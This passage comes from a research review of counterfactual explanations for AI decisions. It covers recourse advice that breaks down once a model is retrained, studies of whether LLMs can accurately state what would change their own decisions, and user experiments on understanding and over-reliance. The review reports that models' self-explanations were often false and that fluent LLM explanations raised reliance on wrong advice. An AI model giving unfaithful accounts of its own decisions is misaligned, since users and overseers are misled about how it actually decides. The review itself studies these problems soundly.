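The advice can also change the model, if enough people follow it. Suppose a bank finds that people with large savings balances usually repay their loans, and advises rejected applicants to increase their balances. Some borrow money from relatives for the week of the application. Their balances rise, but they are no more likely to repay. Once the bank has records of these loans, it finds that balances predict repayment less well, and its next model gives them less weight. Paying off a debt, by contrast, reduces the borrower's monthly costs, so it makes her more able to repay as well as improving her score.

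König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, analyse this difference between changing a cause of being qualified and changing only a sign of it. In their main example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. A master's degree is a cause of being qualified because it teaches people to program. Frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is a sign because good programmers tend to be active there. But software can generate this activity, and if many applicants use such software, the company's next model may give GitHub activity no weight.

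They call advice performatively valid if it still works after people have acted on it and the company has retrained its model on the results. Assuming that no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, they prove that advice can lose this validity in only two ways:

1. The advice tells people to change an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity.
2. The original decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if the advice only tells people to change causes.

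Their example of a psychiatric hospital shows the first problem most clearly. The hospital uses a model to decide whether patients may go out for the day, based on a long-term risk score and a short test of the day's mood. Patients who are turned down learn to give better answers in the test. The answers then become a poorer guide to risk, so the retrained model relies on the long-term score. It rejects everyone who followed the advice to improve their answers but has an unfavourable long-term score.

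The second problem arises when rejected applicants follow advice and the model is then retrained on data that includes them. Suppose the interview model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. In König and colleagues' example, these people work poorly on their own, and a degree would qualify only about 18% of them. If they all get degrees, people with degrees become less qualified on average. Once such applicants make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree and GitHub activity, including people it would have accepted before. König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes remains valid under certain conditions, for example if the unobserved influences on each person are drawn afresh before the second decision.

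They then simulated three kinds of advice: ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse, and improvement-focused recourse, which looks for the easiest action likely to make the person actually qualified. In a test based on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades, retraining the model reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed either of the first two kinds of advice by nearly 80%. Acceptance rates for improvement-focused recourse did not fall in any of the tests. However, König and colleagues deliberately made the signs of qualification easier to change than its causes, so the 80% drop is an example of how badly advice can fail, not an estimate for a typical college.

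Causal recourse can reduce the effort a person needs, but it may still recommend changing a sign of repayment rather than a cause if that is the easiest way to alter the prediction. Improvement-focused recourse rules out such changes, which can make its advice harder to follow. It also requires the bank to know what causes people to repay, and a model that predicts repayment well doesn't provide that knowledge.

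### Language models explaining their own answers

A large language model can produce a counterfactual about its own decision without a separate search program. A doctor might ask what would have to change for the model to rate a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as low risk, and the model might reply that a reading of 110 would be enough. This reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, so it can be false, unlike the result of a search.

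Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested the counterfactuals that seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave for their own predictions. The models predicted income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. The researchers asked each model about every possible combination of feature values, such as all 1,920 combinations of age and education in the income task, to find exactly where its answer changed. They then asked it for a counterfactual in each case and tested the altered case in a new conversation. In half of the tests they asked for any change that would reverse the answer, and in the other half for the smallest one.

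| Request | Answer reversed, income task (average of all models) | Smallest possible change found, all tasks (average of all models) | How far o3's valid answers overshot, by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 97% | 3% | 16% to 50% of the full range |
| The smallest change | 36% | 15% | 1% to 2% of the full range |

When the models were not told to keep changes small, they often chose extreme cases. When o3 had to describe a house it would value at more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house the task allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. These answers were true but told the user almost nothing about which smaller houses o3 would also value above $1.5 million. When told to keep changes small, the models usually made changes too small to alter their predictions, so their explanations were false.

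Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. Unstable answers could explain only a few, since 91% of the invalid counterfactuals they rechecked for one model stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, because the reasoning models almost always identified the closest of several cases. But 30 samples of one model's written reasoning contained no attempt to predict its own answer to the altered case, and they often read as if some other system were making the decision. Telling that model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

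Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) later reported more encouraging results for larger models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the models' own classifications. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that succeeded. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as important.

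Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Newer models have overtaken those used in both studies, so the exact percentages may not apply to the best current systems.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to identify the main reasons for their answer before editing the text. This produced smaller edits that matched people's choices more closely, but fewer of them reversed the answer. A developer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the less faithful version. It is easy to find the edits that fail to reverse the answer by running each edited text through the model again. Checking that no smaller edit would have worked is much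 harder, because a film review has too many possible wordings to test them all.

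## Experiments on whether explanations help people understand a system

A counterfactual explanation can be true, realistic and easy to act on, and still leave its reader unable to predict what the system will decide next. Researchers usually test whether explanations teach people about a system with a two-stage experiment. Participants first see cases with the system's decisions, and some participants also see explanations. Then everyone predicts the system's decisions on new cases without help.

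Asking people to predict a system's decisions in new cases is a stronger test than asking them whether they understand it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand the causes of common phenomena, and a fluent explanation could make them more overconfident. Predicting new cases correctly is harder without having learned something about the system, because remembering earlier answers isn't enough.

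People can predict a system's decisions well without explanations if they already know the subject or spot a pattern in the decisions. A good experiment therefore includes a comparison group that sees the same cases and decisions without explanations. Most researchers also ask participants how satisfied they are or how well they think they understand the system, to compare felt understanding with measured understanding.

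### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, length of the drinking session, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty.

In the first stage, participants guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One practice case was Sarah, who weighed 64 kg and had drunk four units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. The counterfactual group read that she would have been under the limit if she had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group read that she was over the limit because she drank four units, and the comparison group read only that she was over the limit. In the second stage, all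 three groups judged 40 new people without explanations or feedback.

| Group | Correct predictions, both stages | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the people were over the limit, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The counterfactual group gave about two more correct answers in 40 than the group without explanations. This difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large (less than 5% of the time, by the usual standard). The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

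The size of the effect is unclear. Warren and colleagues report a standardised mean difference (the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of scores) of 0.22, but their own averages and spreads imply about 0.6. The larger figure is possible with so few extra correct answers because most participants' scores were close together.

The ranking of the three groups suggests that naming a change helps more than contrast alone, but the difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was too small to confirm this.

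Participants who saw counterfactuals gave much higher ratings for satisfaction and trust than those who saw causal explanations, although both groups learned about the same amount. However, neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of the group without explanations. A "because" statement that repeated a number people could already see may have disappointed them, which would make the counterfactuals look good by comparison.

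Jasper van der Waa and colleagues found a clearer gap between perceived and measured understanding in 2021, using a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. According to Warren and colleagues, people given contrastive rules thought they understood the system better than people given no explanation did, but they were no better at predicting its advice. Contrastive examples didn't improve predictions either. The rules did help people identify the feature that had decided a case. Participants also tended to follow the app's advice when it was wrong.

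### Simple features and familiar subjects

In the drink-driving experiment, the type of feature affected accuracy more than the type of explanation did. Participants predicted the app's verdicts best when they had to consider the person's gender or whether the person had eaten. They also improved on these two features between the first and second stages, with or without explanations, but not on weight, units of alcohol or drinking time.

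Gender and stomach fullness each had only two values in the experiment, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60. A participant can remember that a full stomach helps, but no single weight separates people over the limit from those under it. Warren and colleagues point out that standard counterfactual methods treat both kinds of feature alike. The usual example of a counterfactual explanation, an income of $60,000, uses a feature with many values, which is harder to remember a rule for.

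Four later experiments, with 720 people in total, tested whether it matters how familiar people are with the subject. Some participants used the drink-driving app, and others used an invented app that assessed whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app followed the same logic but used unfamiliar labels, with the chemical's pH replacing units of alcohol and a technical rating replacing a full or empty stomach. Half the participants received counterfactual explanations and half received causal ones. They each rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then judged 16 new cases.

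In the first of these experiments, people correctly predicted 66% of the drink-driving app's verdicts and 56% of the chemical app's. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but the two had the same effect on their accuracy. The earlier gap between perceived helpfulness and accuracy appeared again, even though participants now rated each explanation as they read it instead of giving one overall rating at the end.

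Another of the experiments asked people to imagine that the case was their own and decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. People who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app slightly more often than people who had read causal explanations. This advantage came from cases where the app's verdict was favourable; when it was unfavourable, causal explanations worked better. In both situations, the more useful explanation mentioned the danger: "you would have been over the limit if..." after a favourable verdict, and "you were over the limit because..." after an unfavourable one. Counterfactual wording may therefore have mattered less than drawing attention to the bad outcome.

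The remaining two experiments reversed every verdict and explanation, so that the apps were always wrong. People then predicted the chemical app's verdicts successfully 52% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and the drink-driving app's verdicts only 42% to 43% of the time. Many still predicted the right verdict rather than the app's, even though they had just seen 16 wrong ones.

Prediction is an imperfect measure of understanding, because someone may correctly predict a sensible system's decisions by knowing a lot about the field and little about the system. A loan officer could mispredict a faulty credit model's decisions by assuming that they would match her own.

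### Learning by trial and error

In an invented world, people can't use most of this prior knowledge. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used a game called Alien Zoo, in which players try to make a pack of aliens grow by feeding it leaves. They choose up to six leaves from each of five kinds of plant, and don't know that two of the plants have no effect on growth. The second plant makes the pack grow only if the player also feeds it one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four leaves of the fifth.

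Players made 12 choices. After every second choice, they saw counterfactuals showing what they could have fed the aliens to get a better result. One group received the closest counterfactuals, which changed the player's choice as little as possible. The other group received plausible ones, which had to match a case in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to work better because they would give players a more accurate picture of the data.

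Instead, by the last two rounds, players who received the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs than the other group, though the groups did not differ significantly when averaged over the whole game. Both groups rated the explanations about equally helpful, at about 3.7 out of 5. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual is easier to learn from when it resembles what the player has just done. They analysed data from 74 of the 100 players and excluded the rest under rules set in advance to catch careless answers.

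Pack size is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a player can make the pack grow by copying the suggested meal without working out the rule. The closest counterfactuals helped people play better, but when asked which plants mattered, the people who saw them correctly classified an average of 2.9 out of 5, which was not significantly better than guessing. The other group averaged 3.2.

Kuhl and colleagues also report that people did better with the closest counterfactuals than with no explanation in a separate Alien Zoo study. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Brian Lim and colleagues, in which "what if" explanations of an abstract system did not improve people's performance. In Lim's experiment, people read one explanation after another before the test. Alien Zoo gave participants a goal and let them try each suggestion immediately, which may have helped them learn.

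### Ranges and single targets

Two experiments tested whether people understand counterfactuals better when they give ranges instead of single targets.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues showed 252 people explanations of loan refusals by a random forest that used four features. About half saw a single target for each feature, such as an income of $854, and the rest saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013. The explanations appeared as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. Participants then answered 12 questions about which change was most likely to get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

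People who saw ranges answered an average of 9.2 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for those who saw single targets. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5, and were more satisfied and more trusting. In this experiment, people who thought they understood the system generally scored higher. Showing the explanations as number lines rather than sentences had no significant effect on understanding, but people who saw number lines finished the questions in six minutes on average, compared with eight for those who read sentences.

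Participants' descriptions of their methods help explain the large difference. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 said they checked whether an application's values fell inside them. This method is reliable because the system approves any application that falls within every range. Of the 125 who saw single targets, 45 said they judged how close an application was to the target. This method can fail because the system may still refuse an application that is close to the target.

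But the explanation stayed on the screen while people answered, so the experiment tested how well they could use it as a reference. This is a realistic test of recourse, since an applicant would normally have the bank's letter in front of her too, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict the system's decisions once the explanation was gone. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the results can't show whether, or how much, single targets helped.

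Many participants understood what to change to get a different decision, but not why the change would help. In written comments, 69 of the 252 said they did not see why the system had picked those values. For example, some explanations recommended asking for a larger loan, and a few participants suspected that the lender was "predatory".

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 236 people into four groups, which received no explanation, SHAP feature scores, single-point counterfactuals or ranges. The experiment also included a test without help. A random forest predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, and each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the prediction to be €50,000 lower.

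Participants first saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and an explanation, and estimated the true prices. They then saw 20 more houses without either, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. After each answer in this part, they saw the correct figures and the explanation. For the last 30 houses, they chose whether to give their own estimate or let the AI answer. Half of these houses had three of their ten features hidden. The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation.

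| Task | SHAP scores | Single-point counterfactuals | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating prices with the AI's prediction in view | No significant gain (p = 0.163) | No significant gain (p = 0.079) | More accurate (p < 0.05) |
| Estimating prices without it | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Predicting the AI's output | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
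| Choosing the AI, all features shown | No significant difference | No significant difference | More often (p < 0.01) |
| Choosing the AI, some features hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their evidence is weaker than their claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations". Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced people's errors by just enough to be statistically significant. Single points narrowly missed that threshold (p = 0.079, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time). On the paper's standardised scale, ranges reduced errors by 0.164 and single points by 0.123. The gap between those figures is smaller than the uncertainty in either, so the results don't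 show that ranges are better than single points.

It is also doubtful that the gain reflects a better understanding of the model. People could see the AI's prediction when they made the more accurate estimates, and the AI was generally more accurate than they were. The same group later chose the AI more often. They may therefore have done better simply by staying closer to its predictions. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's output, which was the most direct test of understanding.

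Ranges remain a promising way to present recourse, given the large difference in VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, but neither experiment shows that ranges teach people to predict a system's decisions unaided.

### Felt understanding, control and simple models

Explanations that people like may not improve their performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered questions about what those people would do or prefer. A virtual agent suggested an answer and, for most groups, explained it. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so they tested each kind of explanation at its best rather than a particular program for generating it.

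Participants filled in a questionnaire, with a maximum score of 210, about how well the explanations helped them understand the agent. Those who saw counterfactuals averaged 177, and those who saw no explanation averaged 158. This difference was significant, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly or how much they trusted the agent. The ratings were a poor guide to how many questions people answered correctly, with a correlation of only 0.15. Participants could see the agent's advice, so the experiment measured their decisions rather than their ability to predict the system.

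One proposed remedy is to let people explore explanations for themselves. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that people understood a student admissions algorithm better when they could adjust its explanations with sliders, though it took them longer. The improvement may have come from having control or from seeing more information. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in a laboratory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026).

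The 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, spent half an hour exploring a model whose features were labelled only with letters. Everyone could examine the same ten cases and request as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked from a version of DiCE. One group chose which features the program should tend to change or leave alone. The program varied these settings at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third. Participants then had to say which features mattered, predict new decisions, and choose changes that would reverse a decision.

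| Group | Measured understanding (out of 10) | Felt understanding (out of 7) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 7.7 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Random settings | 7.7 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| Participant's own settings | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.6 | 12.8 |

Control over the settings did not improve measured understanding or satisfaction. People who had it examined more cases and counterfactuals than the group with fixed settings, but found the task harder and more frustrating. They also felt they understood the model less, although they scored about the same. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed version gave people an illusion of understanding. Alternatively, trying out different settings may have made people more aware of what they didn't know.

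With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The model was also simple enough for most participants to score well, which left little room for improvement. Every group received counterfactuals, so the experiment did not test whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation.

Simple, visible models don't need a separate explanation method, but they may not solve the problem either. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of showing people how much each feature counts in a model overall, which is the kind of information a scorecard displays. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, this helped people predict the model's behaviour but made them worse at detecting its mistakes. Someone can therefore pass the standard test of understanding, which is predicting what the model will do, and still be bad at catching its errors.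 This weakens the argument that organisations should use interpretable models so that people can check them, though it doesn't affect the argument that such models make faithful explanations possible.

### Beliefs about the world

People can also learn something false from an explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would change a model's output, but people may think it describes what would change the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* with a fictional friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary.

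They asked 93 people about nine factors that might relate to salary. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise it. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant. One group answered without hearing about any AI system. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse.

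Participants rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom take each step to try to raise his salary. The group that read counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings than both other groups. The prediction alone had no significant effect. Counterfactuals didn't significantly change people's views on how well each factor predicts salary, beyond the effect of hearing about the AI system. This suggests that the counterfactuals specifically changed people's beliefs about causes. Ratings for getting an advanced degree and for choosing between the public and private sectors didn't change significantly, probably because people already believed that these affect pay.

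Tešić and Hahn then tested a remedy on 271 people. Half read a note before the questions and saw reminders along the way. For people who received counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors do not necessarily cause higher salaries, and that the explanations describe only the correlations the system has found. Counterfactuals again raised the ratings when people had not read the note. When they had, the ratings were significantly lower and no longer significantly different from those of people who had seen only the AI's prediction.

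A bank could easily add such a note to a letter at little cost. But participants answered questions about an invented friend immediately after reading the note, so nobody knows how long the effect would last or whether it would hold for people who want a loan themselves. The overall effect in the original experiment was also fairly small.

The mistake matters most when advice concerns a sign that a borrower can repay, such as a large savings balance, rather than a cause of her ability to repay. A borrower who takes the sign for a cause understands the model correctly but misunderstands her own finances.

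### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different tasks, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Explanations seem to help more when people can consult them than when people have to rely on what they learned from them earlier. The largest gain came in VanNostrand and colleagues' loan questions, where people could consult the explanation while answering. Among the tests that people took without the explanation to consult, the drink-driving experiment found a gain of about two cases in 40, and the house-price experiment found none.

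The difficulty of the prediction probably also matters. Warren and colleagues' participants chose between two verdicts based on five features, while Röber and colleagues' participants predicted a price in euros from ten features. A counterfactual that shows what would lower one house's predicted price by €50,000 is little help in predicting the price of a different house.

The choice of comparison group changes what a positive result means. Ranges did much better than single targets, and an experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues, which VanNostrand and colleagues cite, found that showing several counterfactuals instead of one improved both how well people felt they understood and their measured understanding. These results are good reasons to prefer one version of a counterfactual to another, but they don't show that any version is better than no explanation. When researchers did include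 people without explanations, those people often saw dozens of correct decisions, which taught them some of what an explanation would have and made any benefit of explanations harder to detect.

Familiarity with a subject can affect the results in either direction, because it helps people make sense of an explanation but also lets them predict a sensible system without one. VanNostrand and colleagues describe an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which counterfactuals improved measured understanding of a system that predicted reoffending. For a system that classified forest cover, which few people know much about, counterfactuals only made people feel they understood it better. Invented features stop people from using prior knowledge to predict the system, but also from using it to interpret an explanation, as they normally would.

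Lending combines several of the conditions that make a system harder to understand from explanations. Income and debt can take many values, and credit models are unfamiliar to most applicants. Participants in the drink-driving experiment also had 40 cases to learn from, each with its own explanation, whereas a rejected borrower usually gets one letter about one decision.

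## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

A loan officer who works with an AI system has to decide whether to follow its advice. She doesn't have to predict the advice, because it is on her screen. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her accept good advice and reject bad advice, whether or not it teaches her how the system works.

To test whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice, researchers give people a series of cases with known answers. Some participants decide alone, some see the AI's advice, and some see the advice with an explanation.

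### Separating the explanation from the advice

If people who get AI advice with an explanation make better decisions than people who get no advice, the advice alone may be the reason. Comparing them with people who get the same advice without an explanation isolates the effect of the explanation.

Even when explained advice makes people more accurate, they may still be less accurate than the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight earlier experiments in which this happened. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, while the AI was right 87% of the time.

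An explanation can also change people's decisions without improving them. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications with a system that gives the right advice on 80 of them:

| | Unexplained advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice she follows | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Times she agrees with the system | 80 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

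The explanations make her more likely to agree with the system whether it is right or wrong. She gains four correct decisions by accepting more good advice and loses four by accepting more bad advice, so her accuracy stays at 84%. Her over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, rises from 40% to 60%.

The same change in her behaviour would raise her accuracy from 87% to 89.5% if the system were right 90% of the time, but lower it from 78% to 73% if the system were right 60% of the time. A researcher who tests only a very accurate system could therefore conclude that explanations improve people's judgement, even if they only make people more likely to agree with the system.

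### Explanations and over-reliance

Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Participants who got advice without explanations also saw how confident the AI was, so the explanations were compared with a stronger baseline than advice alone. For the reviews, most explanations highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote short arguments for the answers.

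On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence were right 89% of the time. Researchers call this complementary performance, because the person and the AI together do better than either alone. People who also saw explanations were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either.

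Bansal and colleagues found the reason by separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT, but 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, so participants may have learned to distrust it.

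Bansal and colleagues found that highlights chosen by a person did not lead to significantly more accurate decisions than highlights from LIME. They also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because they still had to work out which of the low-confidence answers were wrong.

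Language models can now write explanations that are more fluent than highlighted words. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations affect people's decisions. Each of the 320 participants made 20 judgements, either about whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

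The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Marusich and colleagues had expected the most persuasive explanations to affect reliance the most, but neither persuasive style raised it significantly. In an unplanned analysis, much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. Newer models may write better explanations than GPT-4o, but greater fluency would not obviously help people tell right advice from wrong.

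Röber and colleagues found that ranges produced added reliance of this kind in their house-price experiment, and they call it "demonstrated trust". They consider it better evidence of trust than questionnaire ratings, which are easy to misinterpret.

### Counterfactuals for decision-makers

A counterfactual explanation might discourage people from simply agreeing with an AI system, because it describes a case in which the system would have given the opposite advice. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested counterfactuals on 559 people, who each estimated how likely 30 real American defendants were to commit another crime before trial. One group had no AI advice, one saw a model's risk score, and four groups saw the score with an explanation.

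The model's forecasts were better than those of people working alone. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much of that gap each kind of help closed:

| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 56% |
| Score and every feature that raised or lowered it, ranked by SHAP | 54% |
| Score and the strongest feature in each direction | 47% |
| Score and three varied counterfactuals from DiCE | 45% |
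| Score and three counterfactuals that changed only age, past convictions or severity of the charge | 38% |

Every group that saw a score did better than people working alone, but no group given an explanation did significantly better than the group given only the score. Some participants complained that the counterfactuals described people too unlike the defendant. One wrote that the counterfactuals "told me how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why".

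Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether people used the model reliably, that is, whether they could judge its performance and adjust to it. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was unrelated to how good the forecasts were, with or without explanations. Only people who saw varied counterfactuals had opinions of the model's accuracy that matched its record on the cases they had seen. However, every group with a score, including the one without explanations, gave the model more weight when it was more accurate.

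The explanations did not significantly improve fairness either, measured by the gap between how often participants wrongly rated black and white defendants as high risk. In every group, people lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. This difference was largest with varied counterfactuals, at 0.59 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.15 when the score had no explanation. One participant said they lowered black defendants' scores more because they assumed the algorithm would be racist to some degree.

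The most promising result was that, when the model got a defendant's risk wrong, people who saw varied counterfactuals made significantly better forecasts than people who saw only the score. No other explanation had this effect. Since the counterfactual group did no better overall, this benefit was either small or offset by worse forecasts for other defendants.

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI for Human-AI Collaborative Clinical Decision Making* (2023), Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess how well stroke survivors moved, with help from an AI. Both groups over-relied on the AI's wrong assessments, but 21% less when they saw counterfactual explanations than when they saw explanations that highlighted important features. The 21% figure doesn't show how either kind of explanation compares with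 unexplained advice. With only 17 participants, a few people could also have produced much of the difference.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications alone, with unexplained AI advice, or with AI advice and one of four kinds of explanation. The researchers told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, but deliberately chose applications on which it was right only five times out of eight.

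Cau and Spano predicted that SHAP feature scores would produce the most accurate decisions, but the scores did not. They state in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but their main analysis doesn't support this. The result for counterfactuals (p = 0.0149) missed their threshold of 0.01, and no two groups differed significantly. In a follow-up analysis, counterfactuals did seem to improve accuracy, almost entirely on applications where the AI was wrong. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores.

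These three experiments give some evidence that counterfactuals help people resist bad advice, but neither of the two larger ones shows that counterfactuals lead to better decisions overall than unexplained advice does.

### Explanations that address a person's own answer

According to the contrastive theory, people want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another they had in mind, called the foil. In a yes-or-no decision, the foil is obvious because there is only one other answer. When there are several possible answers, the theory makes the more distinctive prediction that an explanation should work best if it contrasts the AI's answer with the one the person would have given.

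Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including its intensity and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

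To find the foil, Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on the choices of people who had done the task without help. This model predicted the most likely human answer other than the AI's. They then compared that answer with the AI's on intensity, goals and preferences, and had GPT-4 turn the differences into a short text.

Each participant answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. One group never received help. Two groups saw contrastive explanations with other foils, either a random exercise or the participant's own first answer.

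| Type of help | Wrong advice followed | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 58% | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer did significantly better afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations. The difference was about 0.4 of a question out of five after a short session, and nobody knows how long it would last. But people did carry the improved skill over to new cases, which few experiments on explained advice have found.

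The contrastive explanations didn't improve decisions while people had the AI's help. Participants answered 56% to 58% of questions correctly with either contrastive or ordinary explanations, and neither the predicted nor the random foil significantly reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without help on the same questions. The design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong, and usually worse than the AI's answer, so the explanation contrasted two wrong answers without pointing to the right one.

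The experiment gives the contrastive theory only partial support. The theory implies that a person's own answer should be the best foil, since it is the alternative they had in mind. But explanations that used this foil were not significantly better than ordinary ones. They also made people feel less competent and less free to choose, perhaps because the AI kept criticising answers they had already given. Explanations with a predicted foil did better than those with a random one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the character in some way, so the comparison may understate the value of a good foil.

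People learned more from one kind of explanation than from another, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would have learned from the advice alone, because no group received advice without an explanation.

### Experiments with professionals

Most of these participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Professionals might use explanations better because they can tell whether a reason is sensible.

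In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 457 American hospital clinicians use AI advice. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases, the researchers gave them advice from a deliberately biased AI, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays, which could have alerted them to the bias by highlighting irrelevant areas.

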